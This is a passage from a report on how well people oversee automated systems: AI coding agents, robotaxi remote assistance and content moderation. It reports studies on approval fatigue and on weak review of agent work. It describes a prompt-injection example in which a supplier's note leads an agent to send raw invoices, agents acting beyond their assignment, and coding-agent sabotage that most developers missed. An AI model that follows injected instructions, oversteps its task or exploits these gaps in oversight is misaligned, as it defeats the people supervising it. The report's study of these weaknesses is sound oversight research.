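| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the monitor stopped alone.

The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. With a prompt at every step, the payment job from the first section would reach its fiftieth prompt after 25 minutes.

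This is the most direct experimental evidence so far of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts closely after answering many of them. But "fatigue" may be the wrong word, because even a fresh tester may have learned to expect harmless prompts, like the watchers in the previous section. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that people may keep approving out of habit or because they need to get on with their work.

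The fall is also less certain than the overall rate of 13.6%, which has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the figures compare testers who encountered it early with different testers who encountered it late. The comparison is fair if the vendor chose at random when each tester would encounter the command. Otherwise, the late group may include more people who were rushing through prompts from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose the timing or how many testers were in each group.

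The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from the 13.6% about real work. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own code was at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether some people would reliably catch such commands or whether everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of catching one. A company would select better reviewers in the first case and change the task in the second. The dangerous prompt also looked like all the others, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond if the software clearly marked risky commands.

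Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the monitor stopped in this experiment, and a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The planted commands were also of the kind the monitor is built to catch. People might do better against the monitor on commands that are dangerous only because of something the developer knows, for example, that a folder holds the only copy of a client's data.

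Anthropic found a gap in the same direction in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the experiment suggests they will need something better than an ordinary approval prompt to do so.

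### What the prompt shows

Some harmful permission requests look harmless even to a careful reader. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the permission prompt doesn't show that the agent copied raw invoices into the file several steps earlier.

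Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on requests like this. They divided 80 volunteers into groups of 20, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
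| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last version showed the combined effect of the request and the earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked each statement to the logged events it was based on and left the decision to the user.

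Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first version to the last. By the formulas in the previous section, sensitivity rose from 1.3 to 1.8, meaning participants got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, and the criterion fell from 0.75 to 0.19, meaning they became more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. The benefit of reorganising those facts is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate is a 7.9-point fall in the percentage of unsafe requests approved, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the reorganised version.

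These detection rates aren't comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Half the requests were unsafe, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, and 12 decisions are too few for anyone to tire of prompts. The consequence statements in the experiment were also always correct, but in a separate test without participants, the monitor that writes them detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

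The better prompts take about twice as long to answer as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 480 prompts would take the engineer in the payment job nearly four and a half hours, longer than the agent takes to do the work. If only the four irreversible steps needed approval, she would spend just over two minutes. Detailed prompts are therefore practical only if something else picks out the few actions that need them.

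### Fewer prompts and advance rules

If people approve bad requests because they see too many prompts, removing unnecessary prompts should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

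One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight of the required actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to people for approval. The second group saw far fewer harmless prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, but still blocked only 53.9% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% in the first group. The first group's 18 prompts may have been too few to cause fatigue, so filtering could still help in a session with hundreds.

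A third group wrote rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never do it. This group did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions. Its adjusted rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but total time, including writing the rules, wasn't reliably lower.

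The rules themselves did little damage, since people approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead at the time. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the assistant's requests. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment compared whole designs, so it can't isolate a cause. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

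Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a step nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. The study therefore measures how well people hold an agent to its assignment, and only partly how often they overlook actions they would object to.

### Checking finished work

Reviewing work after it is done gives people more time, but they have to know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't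 guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they failed to fix it, they usually didn't suspect a problem. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

The researchers traced where the checking broke down:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
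| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The most common failure was to check the work without running a relevant check. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In the billing task, those checks could miss the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. A manager who counted any extra check as a review would report 92% coverage, more than twice the share of defects that people fixed.

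Activity logs are misleading in another way. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, probably because they were reading and thinking. They also took 10.8 minutes per task instead of 5.8, though they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

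Participants also supervised better after they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often, but chose better checks and interpreted the results more accurately. Practice may account for some of the gain. Seeing tests fail also seemed to help, but for less time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the tests failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so they are weak evidence that a single success restores trust.

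### Redesigning the record of an agent's steps

A reviewer can also look at a trace, the record of what the agent did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, 12 people supervised it on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of the affected participants noticed. The trace recorded this, but participants found it long and repetitive.

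The researchers then tested three shorter summaries on 12 people, some of whom had taken part in the first study. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' comments suggest another reason. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed that process but not the mistakes within each step.

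For the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and highlighted the relevant passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the original trace and half with the new design. With the new design, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, and participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

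The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. Accuracy rose with the new design only because participants wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. The new design may have saved time, but it also made participants more confident when they missed an error. With 12 participants, all of these differences are imprecise, and the interval for the time saved includes zero.

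Hossain and colleagues had more success, perhaps because their display used a separate record of what the agent had done. The checklist in the browser study followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly described a requirement as complete, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it.

### Early and late review

The timing of a review determines both what it can change and how much there is to read. The earlier section on the cost of checking described how Luo and Ding had an AI reviewer comment on web pages at different stages. In their other experiment, an agent wrote a ten-paragraph summary of related research for each of 40 scientific papers, one paragraph at a time. A second model reviewed each draft three times, with the published version available for comparison. The table gives the average quality out of 10 and the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process,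 that the reviewer read.

| Reviews after paragraphs | Quality | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 3.9 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.9 | 511 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.1 | 1,122 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 5.1 | 1,797 |

Timing hardly affected the final quality, but early review achieved about four fifths of the best improvement with less than half the reading. Stopping review early lowered quality more for web pages. Pages reviewed only after the first three stages scored 6.2, compared with 4.4 for unreviewed pages and 7.7 for the best schedule.

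In both experiments the reviewer knew what the finished work should look like and the agent didn't, so review mostly supplied missing instructions, which are worth giving early. But reviewing the first three steps can't catch a dangerous action late in a run. The reviewer was also an AI model, so the results don't show whether a person would pay equal attention at each stage.

People seem to prefer checking at natural stages of the work. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, seven of eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Six said being able to interrupt the agent didn't help, because they still didn't know when to look.

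People may also examine plans more critically than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of individual permission requests. Closer attention can't explain the whole gap, because a plan gives a user more to disagree with. Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. To compare plans, approval prompts and finished results directly, a study would need to show the same people the same errors in all three, and none of these studies did.

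### Several agents at once

Better displays can help one person keep more agents busy. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents, and found that three at once was the most common number. The researchers then built a tool that plans how to divide the work, logs what each agent does and shows which ones are waiting for an answer. Sixteen other developers each had 20 minutes to complete six small coding jobs with the tool, and another 20 minutes for six similar jobs without it.

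| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Jobs finished, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Jobs finished per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Participants also said they could comfortably supervise four agents in future with the tool, compared with 2.6 without it. Neither their sense of control nor their reported success in redirecting the agents improved significantly.

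The experiment left out code review, so it doesn't show how many agents people can check as well as keep working. If every finished job needs the same review as before, 63% more jobs per minute means 63% more review. Even with the tool, participants ran far fewer agents than the 12 per engineer in the earlier calculation. That calculation assumed one question an hour from each agent, but agents doing short jobs need new instructions every few minutes.

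### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these failures are a predictable result of how companies design and deploy agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." Their three-part argument draws on other people's research.

Developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and volume of work, so agents produce more in a single session than anyone can read. Users also have to authorise actions while trying to get their own work done. They cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

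The second part extends to AI agents Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills its supervisors need.

The third part is about training. Developers may treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well. A tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce more such plans and make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't claim to have measured it. The loop depends on developers training on approvals without checking whether anyone looked closely.

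The experiments support the first part best. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident about code they had barely tested. But those participants improved after they saw their results. Anthropic's testers could not learn this way, because each faced only one dangerous command and nothing bad happened if they approved it. Supervision may therefore deteriorate mainly when people never find out what they missed, which is usual at work.

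The evidence for the second part is much weaker. None of these experiments measured whether people lost skill over weeks or months of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on studies of other uses of AI, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Skilled programmers did have an advantage in *Looks Fine to Me*, which suggests that losing skill would make people worse at supervising agents.

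Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools are necessary but insufficient, because a tired person may not use an explanation properly and may trust the agent more because it offers one. The browser study supports this, since a clearer display increased confidence but did not help people catch more errors. The experiment with consequence statements shows that poor prompts cause many of the bad approvals and that better ones prevent some of them, though participants with the best prompt still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

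No one has tested whether better prompts still work after the first few dozen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, hypothesizes that developers make better decisions when they can preview an action's effects, and that they review requests less closely as a session goes on. Repeating Anthropic's experiment with a consequence statement in half the sessions would test both hypotheses.

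Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures that don't depend on reviewers noticing their own lapses, including enforced breaks, task rotation, planted errors, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. They also suggest that users record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, and that agents group related actions for review. Only grouping actions clearly reduces the number of interruptions. Most of the other measures take more human time per action, so an organisation that adopts them without adding staff will have to run fewer agents or leave more actions to automated monitors.

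## Staffing and driver attention in automated driving

People have supervised automated cars on public roads for more than a decade, far longer than any laboratory experiment. With partial automation, software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road throughout, so the attention share should be 100%. In a driverless fleet, nobody watches any one car continuously, and a small remote staff answers requests from many cars.

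### Drivers who have to keep watching

Drivers become less attentive over weeks of using partial automation. In 2020, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 20 volunteers who each borrowed a car for a month. Some drove a Volvo that could keep its distance from the car ahead and stay in its lane. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

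The size of the increase is uncertain because there were so few drivers, and a driver who looks away may still respond. But attention declined over weeks, even though the drivers rested between trips, which fits the explanation that people learn to expect few errors.

Cars try to prevent this with driver monitoring, which uses sensors in the steering wheel or a camera pointed at the driver's face. In a later IIHS study, published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. The car gave 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles, and drivers nearly always responded before the warnings escalated. But as the weeks passed, they spent more of the time around the reminders looking away or doing something else. They had learned to meet the monitoring system's requirements, which took less effort than watching the road.

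Better sensors may help, but when IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 systems on the market in 2024, it judged one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Regulators are starting to require more. China's new safety rules, which take effect in July 2027, include monitoring of whether the driver is ready to take over, according to the Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules follow a fatal 2025 crash involving a Xiaomi car in assisted driving mode.

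### The Tempe crash

Paying someone to watch an automated car doesn't solve the problem of inattention. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and intervene if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report on the crash in 2019.

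The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The 5.6 seconds were about twice the average takeover time in the simulator studies described earlier.

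The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people per car to one, which halved the staff time per mile but removed the only other person in the car who could have noticed that the operator had stopped watching. A camera in the car recorded her, but supervisors rarely reviewed such footage. She had been looking at the phone throughout the trip, so if her earlier trips were similar, even a small random audit of the footage could have revealed the habit.

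Uber's human supervision nominally had full coverage, but nobody was measuring its detection rate. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and began monitoring them in real time.

### Help on request in driverless fleets

Driverless fleets don't depend on people watching them continuously. Much of the public information about their remote staff comes from letters that seven companies sent in early 2026 to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked how often their vehicles need human help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, replied on the same day.

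Waymo calls its system event-driven. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction, it sends a request, which software assigns to a free remote assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant looks at the scene and answers, perhaps by suggesting a path around the obstacle. The car's software then determines whether to use the advice, and the assistant is free to take a request from any other car. Waymo says answers take "a matter of seconds" on average.

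The car may keep moving while it waits for an answer. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests by itself before an assistant answers. For example, a car might send a request about a van that seems to be parked, then detect it pulling away. The number of requests therefore overstates how often cars depend on help. But Waymo gives no percentage, and the remaining requests include those where a car is stopped in the road until somebody replies.

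Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also described systems in which the vehicle initiates requests for help. An assistant who answers a request every minute or two has regular work to do, unlike someone watching a single car, so the vigilance experiments apply only loosely. The risks to worry about are hasty wrong answers and long queues.

### What 70 assistants for 3,000 cars means

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of duty covered about 340 miles and 34 rides, or less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride.

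These averages can mislead, partly because many of the 3,000 cars are parked, charging or being cleaned at any moment. Assuming the moving cars average 15 mph, driving four million miles a week takes about 267,000 hours. On average, about 1,600 cars would be moving at once, or 23 per assistant, and assistants' time on duty would equal 4.4% of driving time.

That 4.4% is an upper limit on the attention share for remote assistance, because assistants also spend time waiting. Nobody outside Waymo knows how much. If assistants were busy half the time and each answer took 30 seconds, each would give 60 answers an hour, or one per 5.7 miles of driving. If they were busy only 5% of the time, it would be one per 57 miles. Both rates are compatible with the staffing ratio, so the ratio reveals little about how often the cars need help.

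Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. The 70 include a specialist team that handles collisions and talks to the police, but not the people who talk to passengers, collect stranded cars or repair them. Waymo describes the assistants as a relatively small portion of the staff who support its fleet.

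The fleet has grown since then. A post on a blog about driverless cars, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), gives a figure of around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles for October. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would cover 57 to 64 vehicles, but it may well have added staff.

Waymo told Markey that requests don't grow in proportion to miles, because better software has "materially reduced" the number per mile. If that is right, each mile needs less supervision, but the total workload can still grow. When mileage rises by 40%, for example, requests per mile must fall by 29% to keep the total constant. Without the request rates, nobody outside the company can check whether they are falling fast enough to offset the growth in mileage.

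### What the companies disclose

All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation refused to disclose how often their vehicles request human help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Most treated the rates as trade secrets. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, also argued that companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. The objection is fair, because a company whose cars request help early and often may look worse than one whose cars make mistakes without requesting it. But it is a reason to adopt a common definition, such as the number of times per thousand miles that a car could not continue until a person answered.

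The replies are more informative about what remote staff may do and how long they work.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Working pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give advice; specialists can also prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph, a tool used only in training as of February 2026 | Shifts of about nine hours, with breaks whenever an assistant logs out |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row |
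| Zoox | Give guidance | Regular breaks, length not stated |
| Aurora | Give advice | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 7¾-hour shifts, with a ten-minute break per 75 minutes worked |

Motional and Nuro also limit their remote staff to guidance. Of these companies, only Tesla lets its staff take direct control of a stuck car. This avoids sending a field crew, but each person can then handle only one car at a time, and a delay in the video link becomes far more dangerous.

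Markey's office focuses heavily on that delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half of them work. The extra tenth of a second would matter to someone steering remotely, but it matters much less when the whole exchange takes several seconds and the car rechecks its surroundings before moving.

Motional gave one of the few figures that show change over time. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were to help a car around unusual stationary obstacles, and the share is now about 6%. The company evidently solved most of a common problem. If the number of other requests had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by 89%, but it could have fallen less or even risen, because these figures are shares rather than rates. The remaining requests may also take longer to answer, as in the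 economic models of referral described earlier.

### When the remote answer is wrong

Remote assistance helps an automated car only if the assistant answers correctly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

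The companies had all assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but this protection is weakest when a car requests help because its system is uncertain. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. In this case, the system was uncertain about the bus, so it had little basis for overriding the answer it received.

Markey's office suggested that a slow connection, or the assistant's lack of a US driving licence, might have contributed. Both are less likely because the assistant was in Michigan, though the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The assistant may also have rushed, since Waymo measures its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, and a yes-or-no question is easy to answer after only a quick glance. Getting a second opinion on questions about school buses would add a few seconds and take very little staff time, because such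 questions must be a small part of the total.

One case isn't enough to calculate an error rate. Waymo would have to publish how many of its assistants' answers its auditors sample and how many they find to be wrong. When an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certificate until they have retrained.

### When many cars need help at once

An average of 43 cars per assistant works only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. The confirmations had worked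 in smaller outages.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and for the first few hours they had no notable trouble. According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's transport regulator, requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. The company suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary congestion caused some of those stops. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, staff or emergency workers had to move it.

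The city reports that the delays also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stationary Waymo car blocked it. Emergency dispatchers, who needed Waymo's hotline to get the cars cleared, called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

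Because such a queue can form quickly, the busiest few minutes determine how many assistants the company needs, even though they add little to the week's work. Suppose 70 assistants are on duty, half of them are busy with ordinary requests, and 800 cars send a question at the same moment. At 30 seconds per answer, the questions take 400 minutes of work, which is less than 0.1% of the assistants' duty time in a week. But the 35 free assistants would need more than 11 minutes to answer them all. Answering them in two minutes would take 200 free assistants, so the company would need 235 on duty instead of 70.

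Larger fleets normally need fewer staff per car, because busy and quiet moments partly cancel out when requests are independent. A rule of thumb from queueing theory is that if requests keep R people busy on average, about R + 2√R people are enough to keep waits short. That is 35 people when R is 25 and 120 when R is 100, so a fleet four times as large needs only 3.4 times the staff. A blackout removes this advantage because cars at dark signals send requests at the same time, and four times as many cars send four times as many requests.

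Remote staff may also take longer to answer in a crisis. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, notes that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car as a separate case. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

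In Wuhan, China, the common cause was in the robotaxis' own system. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 cars run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The city had over 1,000 Apollo Go cars (Caixin Global, 2026), so perhaps a tenth of the local fleet failed together. AP describes a car that displayed a message saying staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. When another passenger called for help, the car hung up automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

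Remote advice may do little for a car whose driving system has failed, so the number of people who can go to the cars limits the pace of recovery. Ten field crews that each need half an hour per car would take five hours to clear 100 cars.

A company can prepare for such peaks without keeping hundreds of people idle. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are too busy. Aurora designs its trucks to pull over safely if they get no reply, although hundreds of vehicles doing that in one neighbourhood could cause a traffic jam. Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions from its cars. It can now mark a region as having lost power, which gives every car there the context it previously lacked. A sudden rise in questions about dead traffic signals also triggers an alert.

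Cars in a blackout send nearly identical requests for help, so one human decision can settle hundreds of them. The learning theory described earlier depends on this kind of saving. But a mistake also becomes more serious, because a wrong decision about a whole district affects every car there rather than one car at one intersection.

### Staffing ratios set by regulators

China has gone furthest in regulating the number of remote staff. A 2022 draft of national rules required a human operator for highly automated cars and either a remote driver or an onboard safety driver for fully automated ones, according to TechNode (2022). The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully autonomous taxis to operate without anyone on board in designated areas, with the city's approval, if there is at least one remote safety officer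 for every three vehicles. Buses still need a person on board, and local authorities can set stricter requirements. Translators at Georgetown University had found no final version of the guidelines by October 2025.

At one safety officer for every three cars, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70 to cover its 3,000 cars, or about 530 to cover only the roughly 1,600 that might be moving at once. The jobs differ somewhat, because a Chinese safety officer must be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency and may be expected to watch the three cars assigned to them.

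A ratio of one officer to every three cars would handle sudden peaks well. If 800 cars requested help at the same moment, 267 officers could answer them all in a minute and a half. But on ordinary days most of those officers would have little to do, and the experiments on rare signals suggest that they would become worse at noticing problems. The ratio also stays the same however often the cars need help. A company that halves its request rate must still employ as many people, so it loses one of the main financial rewards for improving its software.

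The US has no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that after his investigation, Markey asked the national road safety regulator to look into the companies' practices and began work on legislation. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, had already called for regulation after the San Francisco blackout.

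San Francisco wants the rules to focus on emergencies. Its transportation agency, SFMTA, asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of remote operators to vehicles and when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Waymo declined to answer either question, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency. Waymo's worldwide average ratio had already been public for two weeks, but it doesn't show how many operators are available when one city's traffic lights go out.

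## Review workloads in content moderation

Content moderation means finding posts and accounts that break the law or a platform's rules, then removing them, limiting who sees them or leaving them alone. Software has made most of these decisions for years while people review a small share, which makes moderation the longest-running large example of automated decisions with human review. European law requires large social media companies to publish a good deal about their reviewers, whereas robotaxi companies keep their request rates secret.

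### How a post reaches a person

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of software that look for violations. Rate limits stop accounts that act as fast as a bot. Matching software recognises copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely new material is to break a particular rule. Depending on the result, the software leaves a post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a reviewer.

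Confidence thresholds determine which posts go to reviewers. Suppose a platform gets a million posts a day, removes any that its software rates above 95% likely to break a rule, and leaves up any below 20%. If 10,000 posts fall in between and each takes 30 seconds to judge, reviewing them takes about 83 hours of human work a day. Lowering the upper threshold to 90% might take 3,000 posts out of the queue and save 25 of those hours. But if the software's estimates are accurate, it would now wrongly remove about 225 posts that break no rule, one for every seven minutes or so of human work saved. The workload therefore depends on the thresholds as well as the number of posts, and a company can choose how many reviewers it wants and set the thresholds to match.

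Meta ranks the review queue by how severe the material is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. It doesn't give a formula, but multiplying the three factors illustrates the effect. Suppose each view of a call to violence does 20 times as much harm as a view of spam. A post that is 90% likely to be spam, with 1,000 views still to come, scores 0.9 × 1 × 1,000 = 900. A post that is only 30% likely to be a call to violence, with 50,000 views still to come, scores 0.3 × 20 × 50,000 = 300,000, so a reviewer should see it first. Most of the spam post's remaining views may happen before anyone reviews it.

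The reviewer records a decision and the rule behind it, and Meta uses these labels to train its software. A user who disagrees can ask for another review and then go to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Meta also audits random samples of decisions by software and reviewers. Before letting a new tool act, Meta has it log the actions it would have taken, and reviewers check the log.

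### Decisions per moderator

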